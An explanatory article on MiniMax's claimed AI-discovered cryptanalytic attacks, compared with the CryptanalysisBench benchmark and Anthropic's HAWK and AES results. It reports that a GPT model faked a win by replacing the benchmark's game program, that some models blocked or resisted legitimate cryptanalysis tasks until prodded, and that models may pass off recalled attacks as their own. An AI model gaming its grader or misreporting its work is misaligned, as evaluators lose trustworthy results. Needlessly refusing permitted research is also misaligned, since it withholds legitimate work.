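# How MiniMax's internal model took part in its November 2026 cryptanalysis research

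## What MiniMax published on 20 November 2026

MiniMax's Internal Model (MIM) is an unreleased AI model that the Chinese company MiniMax uses for research. In November 2026 the company reported that it had used MIM for cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the design of cryptographic schemes, and that the model had found previously unpublished attacks. None of them affects a standard in everyday use. According to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026), MiniMax said that the findings came mainly from the model and that its research team organised and verified them. This account leaves open questions about the model's share of the work, such as who picked the targets and how much guidance the model had.

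MiniMax is a Shanghai company that develops models for text, video, speech and music. Yan Junjie, a former executive at the software company SenseTime, founded it in 2022, and it raised US$619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to SpaceDaily's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). Its best-known consumer product at the time was the video generator Hailuo AI. Since then the business has shifted towards companies and developers. Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* put revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $120 million, nearly four times that of a year earlier, and the net loss at $358 million. Yan told investors on the same occasion that text models get roughly four times the training resources of video models.

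MiniMax described the cryptographic work in a post on its website, *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, calling MIM an "internal-only research model" and the activity "automated cryptanalysis". *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company also released eight analysis reports with code that anyone can run. Because MiniMax keeps the model internal, outsiders can repeat the attacks but not the search that led to them.

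Press accounts give two dates because MiniMax published the work on Friday 20 November 2026 and publicised it on Sunday 22 November. The post is dated 20 November, and TechNode gives the same date for the release of the papers and code. Stored copies of the post go back to 21 November. *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, places the announcement on the evening of 22 November, on the company's official account on the messaging service WeChat.

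### What cryptanalysts attack

A cryptanalyst starts from the description of a whole cryptographic scheme, which modern designers generally publish, and looks for mathematical structure that offers a shortcut. Only the key, a string of bits, is secret, and a good design leaves the attacker with nothing much better than trying keys one after another. *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案*, an article in the Chinese trade publication Leiphone, compares cryptanalysis to studying a burglar-proof lock whose blueprint lies open on the table. The article also distinguishes cryptanalysis from password guessing, which targets one person's account rather than a whole scheme.

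A successful attack also does damage on a larger scale. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench*, a paper from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and other institutions, that breaking a scheme undermines every system built on it at once. A break may also compromise past systems, and the affected standards are built into hardware and protocols that take years to replace.

MiniMax's results involve five kinds of cryptographic scheme, and a visit to a secure web page can involve all of them. A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key. Browsers use this to confirm that they have reached the genuine site. Key encapsulation lets two parties who share no secret agree on one over an open line. A block cipher uses a shared key to scramble data in fixed-size blocks, putting each block through many rounds of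 a similar operation. Authenticated encryption scrambles data and adds a check value that lets the recipient detect tampering. A hash function condenses an input of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length.

What counts as a break depends on the kind of algorithm. An attacker can break a signature scheme by forging a signature without the private key, and authenticated encryption by forging a message that the recipient's software accepts. The usual goal against a hash function is to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Attackers of block ciphers and key encapsulation typically want the secret key or the shared secret. Cryptographers define each goal as a game, with exact rules about what the attacker may see and ask for, and an exact condition for winning.

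### Flaws, bugs and the cost of an attack

A design flaw in a cryptographic scheme is a fault in its mathematics, which careful programming can't remove. An implementation bug is a mistake in the code, and a programmer can often correct it in a line or two without changing the design. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from the American AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude first found implementation bugs in widely used cryptographic libraries and only later found design flaws in the algorithms themselves.

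MiniMax makes the same distinction, explaining that cryptanalysis targets the design, unlike software vulnerability research. Its post also lists more than a dozen previously unreported bugs in reference code, the official programs that designers publish with their schemes. One signature scheme's program accepted forgeries because its code had a single ampersand where two belonged. This is a real find, since earlier reviewers had missed it, but by MiniMax's own definition it is not cryptanalysis. Any count of "broken" schemes that includes both kinds of flaw will overstate what the model achieved against the mathematics. The two kinds are sometimes hard to separate. Fluri and colleagues found schemes with specifications so loose that a gap in the description led to the weakness in the code.

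The amount of computation an attack needs matters as much as the kind of attack it is. Suppose the designers of a scheme promise 128 bits of security, meaning that the best attack should need about $2^{128}$ operations, and someone finds an attack that needs $2^{90}$. (The example comes from Fluri and colleagues.) That is more than 200 billion times fewer operations than promised, but a machine performing a trillion operations a second would still need about 39 million years to finish. This is a theoretical attack, which needs less computation than the best known method but still too much to run. A practical attack can be run to completion on real computers.

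The distance between the two can be short. AES, the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key, has ten rounds in its 128-bit version, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin. According to figures that Fluri and colleagues collected, the best attack on five rounds takes roughly $2^{16}$ operations, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Six rounds take about $2^{40}$, or around a trillion, which is still feasible. Seven take about $2^{100}$, which is not. So a claim to have broken a block cipher means little without the number of rounds, and a practical attack on a reduced version does not break the full cipher.

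In its summary of what MIM achieved, MiniMax says the model identified previously unknown structural flaws and turned several theoretical attacks into practical ones. For the attacks made practical, at least part of the weakness was already in the literature, and the new contribution is reducing the resources needed so that the attack can be run.

### The three groups of results

MiniMax sorts its results into three areas. The first consists of old entries in competitions held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST chooses many of its cryptographic standards this way: designers from around the world submit candidates, other cryptographers spend years attacking them, and the field shrinks round by round. Fluri and colleagues drew most of their benchmark, CryptanalysisBench, from four of these contests:

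| Competition | Years | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997–2000 | a block cipher |
| SHA-3 | 2008–2012 | a hash function |
| Lightweight cryptography | 2019–2023 | authenticated encryption for small devices |
| Post-quantum cryptography | since 2016 | signatures and key encapsulation that resist quantum computers |

The benchmark has 191 tasks. MiniMax ran MIM on Tier 2, the 142 tasks for which the benchmark's makers knew of no practical attack, and reported the first practical attacks on several of the candidates there. It preferred unbroken schemes because, when a scheme has already been broken, it is hard to tell whether a model derived the attack itself or reproduced it from the paper.

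Schemes with "no known practical attack" have received very different amounts of scrutiny, though. Some Tier 2 schemes reached the final of their competition and withstood years of expert attention, while others dropped out early and were little studied. Fluri and colleagues think it plausible that practical attacks on the neglected schemes exist and nobody has explored them, or that techniques developed since would now succeed. A hash function submitted in 2008 may therefore have gone without a practical attack as much because few people studied it as because it was hard to break, and this depends on the particular scheme.

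The second area covers designs from recent papers at leading cryptography conferences and in journals, and some competition winners. MiniMax reported forging authenticated messages or recovering keys in several constructions, and attacking more rounds of a recent block cipher than anyone had before. Referees had approved the published designs, which gives some assurance, but conference review doesn't subject a scheme to years of attacks by rival teams, as a NIST competition can.

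In the third area, MIM worked on public challenges. Much of public-key cryptography rests on mathematical problems believed to be hard. To test how hard they are, organisers publish instances in graded sizes and withhold the answers. MiniMax reported solving dozens of previously unsolved instances, hundreds to tens of thousands of times as fast as the best previous solvers. Solving such instances shows how large a key must be to resist attack, but does not necessarily expose a flaw in a design. Part of the gain can also come from faster software, and MiniMax credits a combination of algebra and systems engineering.

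### Why MiniMax chose cryptanalysis

MiniMax presents the work as a test of its model as well as a contribution to cryptography. Cryptanalysis requires both mathematics and programming, because the model has to turn a derivation into a program that carries out the attack within fixed limits on data and computing power. An error in either the mathematics or the code makes the attack fail. According to Leiphone, derivations can run to hundreds of steps, and a single wrong sign or missing bit produces gibberish. The outcome is easy to judge because the program either recovers the secret or does not, which MiniMax says leaves "zero room for hallucination".

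Fluri and colleagues had built their benchmark on much the same reasoning some months earlier. A submitted attack runs against a fresh instance of the game, with new random secrets, so no human grader or second model has to judge it. They add that, although the form of a proof can matter in mathematics, every working attack counts because an inelegant attack on a real scheme does as much harm as an elegant one.

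The argument works well for practical attacks. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend to theoretical attacks, because nobody can run them and someone has to check the reasoning instead. MiniMax's results seem to include a few theoretical attacks. Leiphone mentions new theoretical records on 9 to 12 rounds of ARADI, a block cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2024, and a practical attack on fewer rounds.

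A further limit matters more for judging the model's part in the work. A working program proves that the attack works, but it does not show whether the model or a researcher had the decisive idea, or how many attempts failed first. Faisal noted that MiniMax reported selected successes and did not say how many schemes resisted. "Zero room for hallucination" is therefore a fair description of the finished attack, but it does not apply to the account of how the attack was developed.

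### Standards in use

The targets were old competition candidates, research designs and challenge problems. TechNode stated that the published work establishes no attack on mainstream standards such as AES, RSA (a public-key system) or SHA-256 (a hash function). According to Faisal, MiniMax also said that its findings did not affect deployed standards.

Tier 2, the set on which MiniMax says it evaluated the model, nevertheless includes AES, both at full strength and in weakened versions. No account of the work mentions a result against AES. MIM presumably failed to break the full cipher, as everyone else has, but MiniMax has not disclosed how the model did on the weakened versions.

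Readers who remember alarm about broken encryption from those weeks are probably thinking of the rumours that preceded research from Anthropic, not MiniMax. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of these rumours in late November, including false claims on social media that RSA had been broken. Anthropic's research appeared on 30 November and concerned quantum attacks on two newer standards, with no immediate threat to either. On 3 December, NIST (2026) responded to Anthropic's results by saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and did not mention MiniMax.

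## July 2026: how people and models shared the work in earlier AI cryptanalysis

MiniMax measures its results against two publications from July 2026. One is CryptanalysisBench, from which it took its Tier 2 targets. The other is Anthropic's account of how its model Claude Mythos Preview found new attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on AES reduced from ten rounds to seven. Both describe in some detail what the people and the models each did. Their authorship overlaps, since three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic and two of those three, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, wrote the AES paper.

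### The benchmark's tasks

CryptanalysisBench came out on 20 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). Fluri and colleagues took 183 of its 191 schemes from the four NIST competitions and added eight from elsewhere, including the cipher ChaCha and AIMer, a winner of the Korean post-quantum competition.

Tier 1 consists of 49 schemes with a published practical attack. Tier 2 consists of 135 NIST candidates and seven production-strength ciphers, including AES and ChaCha, that also serve as a "challenge set" for future models. The 142 schemes in Tier 2 have no known practical attack, except for RankSign, Rainbow, SHAMATA and DAGS, which have practical attacks that run too slowly for Tier 1.

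Most Tier 2 schemes are probably too strong for a model to break outright, so the benchmark also includes weakened versions in three grades. The easiest should take $2^{30}$ to $2^{40}$ operations to break, and the hardest $2^{60}$ to $2^{80}$. Where cryptographers had no standard way to weaken a scheme, Fluri and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, propose the changes. This sometimes introduced faults unrelated to the original design. Eight or nine of each tested model's wins came from such faults.

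### What a model gets and what counts as a break

The model works in an isolated environment with the scheme's source code, eight processor cores and 20 GB of memory. The secret keys are in a second environment, which answers only the queries that the rules of the game allow. After exploring for two hours, the model must provide a script that wins the game without further help, and the script can then run for up to two hours. If several games apply to a scheme, the model picks one. It may use the internet to install software but not to look up the scheme, and Fluri and colleagues checked the logs afterwards for violations.

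People also influence the runs through standing instructions, which are the same for every scheme. In these, they give the model no hint about where a weakness might lie. They tell it that the work is legitimate research, ask it to reason from first principles rather than recall a known attack, and say that an efficient break exists, although for most of Tier 2 nobody knows whether one does. The reassurance about legitimacy had a practical purpose, because some models decline this kind of work. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the tasks.

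If the goal is to recover a key, forge a message or find a collision, the grading program checks the answer directly. Other games ask the attacker to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, and a coin toss would win half of those. The script therefore plays 20 times and has to win at least 17. The chance of managing that by guessing is

$$\sum_{i=17}^{20}\binom{20}{i}2^{-20}\approx 0.0013,$$

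or about one in 770. Each model attempted every task twice, and one success was enough.

Automatic grading is only as reliable as the barrier between the model and the grader. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and set up a fake one that reported a win, and the grader accepted the win. Fluri and colleagues also read the records of successful runs to see what each attack had exploited, which the grader can't do.

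### The July scores

Fluri and colleagues tested three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it.

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken | Tier 2 at full strength | Tier 2 schemes broken in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 of 49 (65%) | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 5.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 of 49 (76%) | 6.7% | 29 |
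| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 49 (76%) | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 of 49 (86%) | 8.9% | 61 |

Each model broke between six and 12 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, and the five models together broke 14 different schemes. Only two of the 14 had a design flaw, while two had gaps in their specifications and ten had implementation bugs. The design flaws were in SpoC, an authenticated encryption scheme, and KINDI, a key encapsulation scheme. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 broke SpoC independently in the same way. In KINDI, Mythos 5 also found an error in the designers' published security proof.

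The count that MiniMax later reported for MIM needs to be sorted the same way. Scores also depend on the time limit, so a longer run can raise a laboratory's score a good deal without any improvement in the model. When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, and its total for Tier 2 rose from 61 to 75. It also broke nine more Tier 2 schemes at full strength, mostly through implementation bugs. In about 49 of the 57 Tier 2 tasks it newly solved, the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run but lacked the time to turn it into a working attack.

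It is harder to rule out that the models remembered known attacks. Mythos 5 wrote during one run that known attacks on the scheme existed, but that it had to work from first principles. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that such an instruction may lead a model to present a recalled attack as its own derivation. AIMer was a partial check, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the stated end of the models' training data. Several models recovered the secret with a simpler method when they could collect enough data, but none reproduced the published one.

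### HAWK: one researcher and a team of agents

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) appeared eight days after the benchmark. It describes two projects with Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that Fluri and colleagues tested. In these projects, the model had days rather than hours, and a person followed its progress.

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review at NIST over two years. The Anthropic researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, the mathematics HAWK relies on. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to mathematical software and published papers, and sent one another messages. Anthropic describes the researcher's contribution as project management, such as advice on how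 to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but a second got it to work, and after exchanging more messages the two agreed that they had an attack.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours, and the model's usage cost roughly $100,000. That sum does not include the researcher's time.

In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that recovering a key takes $2^{108}$ operations for HAWK-512, down from $2^{150}$, and $2^{182}$ for the larger HAWK-1024, down from $2^{288}$. The attack is therefore theoretical against both of these sizes, which were proposed for real use. It is practical against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for cryptanalysts, where The Hacker News gives an expected running time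 of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. MiniMax later said MIM had improved on this result. Anthropic had informed HAWK's designers in June. The designers confirmed the central finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July, a day after publication, because the obvious repairs would have made it uncompetitive.

Much of the attack relied on earlier human work. Two mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make HAWK vulnerable, and the model's main contribution was to find one. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, remarked in a workshop talk that HAWK's own team knew most of the ingredients well. One was a technique by Léo Ducas, who had helped design HAWK. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) gives the full chronology. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic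 method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the model as helping to uncover the weakness, a more modest description than Anthropic's "mostly autonomously".

### AES: five short messages

The model was less willing to work on AES. One of Anthropic's researchers had built a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, and asked for an attack that improved on the best known one. At the end of the first runs, the model insisted that AES was too well studied for anything easy to remain, and that a different outcome would require a different target.

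Anthropic published the replies, spelling mistakes included. In the first, the researcher complained that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and needed a good deal of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas, and it made some progress on six rounds of AES. The researcher then asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?", meaning seven rounds. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more messages, asking for new attacks of the kind a top researcher would look for, stopping the model from switching to a different cipher, and finally telling it again to ignore easy results.

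None of the five messages contains a mathematical hint, and in that sense the idea was the model's. But without them, the model would have reported that there was nothing to find or switched to an easier cipher. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walkthrough of the result for programmers, similarly notes that the model did not decide to study AES or to publish anything. People chose the target, kept the model working on it and decided what would count as a worthwhile result.

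The key idea appeared after about three days, and refining it took a few more. By then the model had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments), and the cost had again reached roughly $100,000. Anthropic estimates that the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its 2013 predecessor. It remains theoretical because it requires about $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under one key.

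Cryptographers were already close to the same idea. In *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also speed up the 2013 attack, and they too exploit the algebra inside AES's substitution table. They submitted the paper on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, so they had presumably done most of the work without knowing of Anthropic's result.

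### Checking as the bottleneck

Anthropic could check the practical HAWK attack by running it. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The model had developed the attack in about a week, while the researchers spent several hundred hours in total learning the necessary cryptography, checking the attack, and writing the paper.

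Nasr and Carlini describe their checks in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. They ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES, they recovered all 50 keys they tried, but only by using their knowledge of each key to skip two steps that are too large to carry out. They also had a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematics, that false matches would be rare if the data behave randomly. They admit that having people mainly verify a model's output "feels uncomfortable".

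The cryptographer Matthew Green took this up the next day on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, under the heading "Verifiability is now the bottleneck". He complained that models are good at producing real results but even better at producing results that only look real, so they often create more work for human experts. He exempted attacks that anyone can run, like the one on HAWK-256. Formal proofs help with speed-ups on paper, but an expert still has to check that the computer has verified the theorem that matters. Green was unsure how real the AES speed-up would be if anybody could run the attack.

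Models have also helped with checking. In June, four researchers proposed a far more damaging attack on HAWK that depended on several unproven assumptions. Saarinen tested it over two days with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that one of the assumptions did not hold. He worked in small steps, with perhaps a few hundred prompts and a test at each stage. He objected to the impression that a single prompt is enough to do research, which he blamed on OpenAI and Anthropic. Saarinen, a specialist, steered the models closely and had an answer within days, whereas the AES researchers steered very little and then spent a month checking the answer.

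### How much the July publications disclose

Fluri and colleagues disclosed the most. Their benchmark paper includes their entire standing instructions, the hardware and time limits, and the failures as well as the successes.

For AES, Anthropic released its researcher's main prompts and a record of the model's reasoning in the session that produced the key idea. According to its preface (Anthropic, 2026), the record is a rewrite that keeps every action the model took but summarises the programs it ran and their output, and no person edited any of the text except the preface. For HAWK, Anthropic reported the hours, the cost and the operator's background, but did not release the messages. It does not explain why it chose HAWK or say how many schemes the model made no progress on.

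It also uses the word "autonomous" loosely. It describes the HAWK work as "semi-autonomous" in one passage and "mostly" autonomous in another, and the AES attack as a fully autonomous discovery despite the five messages. The label is therefore a poor basis for comparing MIM with Mythos. It is more useful to compare who picked each target, what the model was told, how long it ran and at what cost, how often it failed, and who checked the result.

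## The benchmark runs: what the model is said to have done alone

MiniMax's strongest claim of independence concerns its runs on Tier 2 of CryptanalysisBench. Fluri and colleagues had chosen the targets months earlier, so nobody at MiniMax had to guess which schemes were weak. MiniMax says it used "the same setup as the original paper". Taken literally, this means that people gave the model no input between the start of a run and the finished attack script, not even short messages like those that kept Anthropic's model working on AES.

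### How closely MiniMax followed the benchmark

Some details of the published results do not fit the benchmark's setup. According to Leiphone, MIM received no hints, only public papers and reference code, but the benchmark forbids models from looking up the scheme. The papers may have been only the designers' own specifications. If they included earlier attacks, however, MIM had help that the models tested in July did not.

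Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of such help by rerunning Tier 1 and supplying a description of the known attack each time. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 45 of the 49 schemes instead of 36, while Claude Sonnet 5 broke three more than before and Claude Mythos 5 only two more. The descriptions mostly helped by directing a model towards a goal it could reach, and seldom by supplying mathematics it lacked. The effect would probably be smaller on Tier 2, because its literature contains hardly any attacks that a model could simply program and run.

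The runs also differed in how they handled faulty code. Fluri and colleagues deliberately left the bugs in the reference code, because the corrected programs would have differed from those the designers published. MiniMax says MIM patched bugs in the code of two related schemes, LOCKER and ROLLO-I, before attacking the mathematics. In those cases, its target was slightly different from that of the July models.

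MiniMax reports attacks that finish in a fraction of a second and work at every output length or parameter setting. The benchmark does not reward that speed or generality, because a script may run for two hours and has to win only one game. Probably the benchmark runs exposed the weaknesses and further work turned them into the published attacks. MiniMax has not disclosed whether MIM did that work alone.

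Fluri and colleagues found that in many of the sixteen-hour runs that Mythos 5 still failed, the model had a valid collision or the right key but did not deliver a working script. They expect that "modest human intervention at the point of delivery" would raise scores well beyond what they measured. A person could therefore turn a failed run into a success without contributing any cryptanalytic ideas.

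### "Blind" and "independent"

MiniMax calls its attack on the hash function Waterfall-256 a "blind run" but does not define the term. Leiphone comes closest to a definition when it reports that the model had no hints in any of the Tier 2 tests. If that is what the term means, nobody told MIM where to look for a weakness. Its training or the papers it received may still have covered earlier work on the scheme.

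The phrase "independent reasoning traces" is vaguer. A reasoning trace is the record of what a model writes while it works. MiniMax says these traces show that MIM can analyse the underlying mathematics directly. "Independent" could mean that nobody steered the model, that it did not follow a published attack, or that the traces come from separate runs. Anyone with the complete traces and the instructions could check for steering, but these records would be less useful for ruling out that the model remembered a published attack.

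No account of the release mentions any traces. The prompts, the number of attempts per scheme, the length of the runs and their cost are also undisclosed.

MiniMax reports how long the finished attacks take to run, but not how long the model took to find them. Faisal's statement that in some cases MIM "did the job in seconds" refers to the running time of the finished attack.

### Four attacks on designs

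MiniMax names four NIST candidates that MIM broke at full strength through the design itself.

| Scheme | Type | Reported result | Running time of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | hash function | collisions at all output lengths | 0.045 seconds on one core |
| Blender-256 | hash function | collisions in the full function | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one core |
| LOCKER | key encapsulation | the shared secret, for all parameter sets | 2 seconds |
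| ROLLO-I-128 | key encapsulation | an equivalent secret key, from the public key | about 6 seconds on one core |

**Waterfall-256.** In the year Waterfall was submitted, *Collision Attack on the Waterfall Hash Function* (Fluhrer, 2008) described a method that appeared to find collisions in about $2^{70}$ steps at every output length. A sound hash function with a 256-bit output should require about $2^{128}$. Fluhrer qualified the result with "if correct", and according to MiniMax nobody had ever constructed a colliding pair.

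Leiphone says the earlier theoretical attack would have taken a supercomputer ten thousand years. That is hard to reconcile with Fluhrer's estimate of $2^{70}$ steps, which a machine performing a trillion steps a second would finish in about 37 years. Supercomputers are much faster than that, though the attack was still out of reach for most people in 2008.

In its summary, MiniMax credits MIM with building the practical attack but does not break the work into steps. Leiphone reports that the model found a pattern of input changes that does not spread through the scrambling, needed one pass where the traditional method needs two, and made the search at each step 256 times smaller. It puts the fastest collision at 3.5 milliseconds and a more stable version at just under 0.05 seconds. The comparison with a traditional method suggests that MIM improved on an existing approach. MiniMax has not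 disclosed whether that approach was Fluhrer's or whether the model had seen the paper.

Other models had also made progress on Waterfall. Fluri and colleagues report that in July Mythos 5 broke the hardest of the benchmark's weakened versions by genuine cryptanalysis. MIM's result is a clear advance because it applies to the full function, but it was a smaller step than the 18 years without a practical attack suggest.

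**Blender-256.** MiniMax says that the collision resistance of the full function "had remained unbroken since submission". This is true only of practical attacks. The ECRYPT Hash Function Website's *Blender* page, part of a catalogue of published attacks, lists a 2009 collision attack by Vlastimil Klima that works at every output length $n$. It needs about $10\cdot 2^{n/4}$ calls to the function's inner building block. For Blender-256 that comes to

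$$10\cdot 2^{64}\approx 1.8\times 10^{20},$$

again far below the $2^{128}$ that a sound design should require. The ECRYPT Hash Function Website also lists two attacks from 2008 that came with worked examples. Klima had found two inputs with nearly the same fingerprint. Liangyu Xu had found a collision under easier rules, which let the attacker choose the function's starting state. So Blender was already in poor shape, and MiniMax's new contribution is the first practical collision under the normal rules.

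Blender also best shows what may have changed since July. Models had already beaten it at full strength, but only through faults in the reference code, which MiniMax describes as bugs related to the 64-bit word size. MiniMax says MIM found those bugs and also broke the underlying construction. Fixing the code would stop the July attacks but not MIM's attack on the construction, a difference the benchmark's score would not reflect.

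How MIM found the weakness in Blender's construction is less clear than for Waterfall, because MiniMax's summary gives no steps and Leiphone's account of the NIST candidates omits Blender. MIM's rediscovery of the code bugs may not have been independent. Fluri and colleagues had named Blender among the schemes with faulty code four months earlier, and MiniMax has not said whether MIM's training data includes their paper.

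LOCKER and ROLLO-I are related schemes. During the NIST competition, LOCKER merged with LAKE and Ouroboros-R to form ROLLO, which reached the second round. The security of both schemes depends on how hard it is to remove errors that the sender has deliberately added to a coded message. The "rank metric" measures the size of those errors.

MiniMax says no practical key-recovery attack existed against the full parameters of LOCKER or LAKE. The July models had beaten both schemes at full strength, but again only by attacking the schemes' code. MiniMax credits MIM with first patching memory-handling bugs and then solving the decoding problem directly. The patching departs from the benchmark's rules, but it strengthens the result because the bugs MIM removed can't explain the attack's success.

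The main obstacle was the size of the calculation. Leiphone reports that the usual approach to LOCKER produces a table of equations with 572 million columns, which would take up 42 petabytes. MIM reduced the table to 2,240 columns and 58 megabytes by exploiting symmetries and removing unnecessary unknowns, cutting the memory required by a factor of roughly 700 million. That factor is relative to the usual approach, however, and neither MiniMax nor Leiphone says how much memory the best earlier attack would have used.

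The July models tended to fail at this kind of step. Fluri and colleagues found that a model usually understood a Tier 2 scheme correctly, then handed the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. They saw the same pattern with the signature scheme AIMer, where models succeeded when they wrote a small solver and failed when they passed the same algebra to a standard mathematics package. If MIM reworked the LOCKER equations without help, it got past a problem that had stopped much of the earlier work.

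The attack on LOCKER recovers a shared secret that protects a single exchange, so an attacker would have to repeat the calculation for the next one. For ROLLO-I-128, MIM recovered an equivalent secret key, which works as well as the original and exposes every exchange made with the corresponding public key.

Leiphone reports that the ROLLO attack applies to the 2019 version, and that MIM tried its general method on 27 configurations and set new academic records on 14. The other 13 evidently did not yield records. The accounts of the NIST work give no other figure that indicates how often an attempt fell short of a new result. The benchmark counts ROLLO's component schemes as separate tasks, so at least some of this work probably went beyond the benchmark.

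### Bugs in the reference code

MiniMax lists the implementation bugs separately from the attacks on designs and names ten affected schemes.

The clearest example is DRS, a signature scheme from the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition whose official program lacked an ampersand. A program that verifies signatures should accept one only if it passes every check. In the programming language C, two ampersands between two conditions test whether both are true, while a single ampersand compares two numbers bit by bit. The results often agree, but they can differ because C treats any nonzero number as true. Joining 1 and 2 with two ampersands gives "true", whereas a single ampersand gives 0, or false, because the two numbers have no 1 in the same binary position.

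MIM used the mistake to get past the checks in the DRS program and forge signatures for all parameter sets in 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. It needed only the public key and did not have to get the key's owner to sign anything.

This is a serious fault in the program, but it does not affect the design of DRS or the difficulty of the mathematical problem behind it. A correct verifier written from the specification would not have the bug, and adding one character fixes the official version. Under the benchmark's rules, though, a successful forgery counts as a full-strength break, so a model would earn as much credit for the DRS typing error as for the design flaw in SpoC.

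MiniMax also reports concrete consequences for two second-round candidates. In RQC-128, a leak in how the program generates random values let MIM recover encrypted messages in 0.41 seconds. In LAC-128, a mistake in handling failed decryptions removed the protection against attackers who submit their own ciphertexts. MiniMax says the bugs in KCL and LEDAkem weakened security. For ISAP, Shamash, QC-MDPC KEM, REMUS-N1 and ForkAE, it lists faults such as skipped rounds and out-of-bounds memory access but doesn't describe a resulting attack.

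None of these ten schemes is among the 14 that the July models broke at full strength in two-hour runs. But Fluri and colleagues do not name the other schemes that Mythos 5 broke in its sixteen-hour runs, so some of MIM's bugs may have been found earlier without being described publicly. The post-quantum candidates date from 2017 and the lightweight ones from 2019, so Leiphone exaggerates in saying that the code had been open to public inspection for more than a decade.

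### The missing total

In July, the five models each managed 6 to 12 Tier 2 schemes, not counting weakened versions. MiniMax gives only examples of its own Tier 2 results and has published no total to compare with that range, with or without weakened versions. Leiphone bases its claim that MiniMax's work broke through a ceiling on the July range, which it wrongly attributes to the strongest model alone.

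The named schemes do not establish the model's total score. MiniMax describes successful attacks on six benchmark schemes: Waterfall, Blender, LOCKER, DRS, RQC and LAC. This count omits ROLLO because the benchmark counts its components. Adding the seven other schemes with buggy code brings the number to 13. Six would equal the lowest July score at full strength, and 13 would be one more than the highest. Since MiniMax gave only examples, the true total could also be well above 13. Even then, the comparison would depend on the time limit, because Mythos 5 reached 21 when it had sixteen hours per task.

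A list of successes also makes any model look good. If a report on Mythos 5's July results had described only SpoC and KINDI, readers would not have guessed that the model failed on more than 90% of Tier 2 schemes at full strength.

Comparing MIM with the July models would require its failures as well as its successes, with separate results for full-strength and weakened versions. It would also require knowing how many attempts MIM had, how long they lasted and whether it worked with earlier papers or corrected code. A percentage of all 142 tasks would still be hard to interpret by itself, because nobody knows how many of the schemes have a practical attack.

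The list does support a narrower comparison with the July models, which together found design flaws in only two full-strength schemes in two-hour runs. MiniMax reports attacks on the designs of three benchmark schemes, and further successes could only raise that number. If the three attacks hold up, MIM has already beaten the July models' combined result on the hardest kind of break, although it may have had more time and help.

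## Research designs and public challenges: what people chose and what the model added

MiniMax took the targets for its benchmark runs from a list that other researchers had drawn up, but someone had to choose the published designs and public challenges. MiniMax writes of the published designs that "we extended our scope", where "we" means the research team. It has not disclosed how many designs it tried, how the team chose the targets, or whether MIM proposed any of them.

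Choosing a good target is part of a cryptographer's skill. The leading cryptography conferences publish hundreds of papers a year, and most of the designs in them will not be broken in a few days. A cryptographer who spots a design with a risky shortcut, or notices that a newly published attack could run much faster, has narrowed the search a good deal.

It also matters how much of each attack already existed. A model may find a weakness that nobody had described, change the mathematics of a published attack so that it needs fewer operations, or write a faster program for the same mathematics. A running time does not show whether a gain came from better mathematics or faster code. Comparing gains across key sizes can help, because faster code gives roughly the same gain at every size, while the gain from better mathematics can grow with larger keys.

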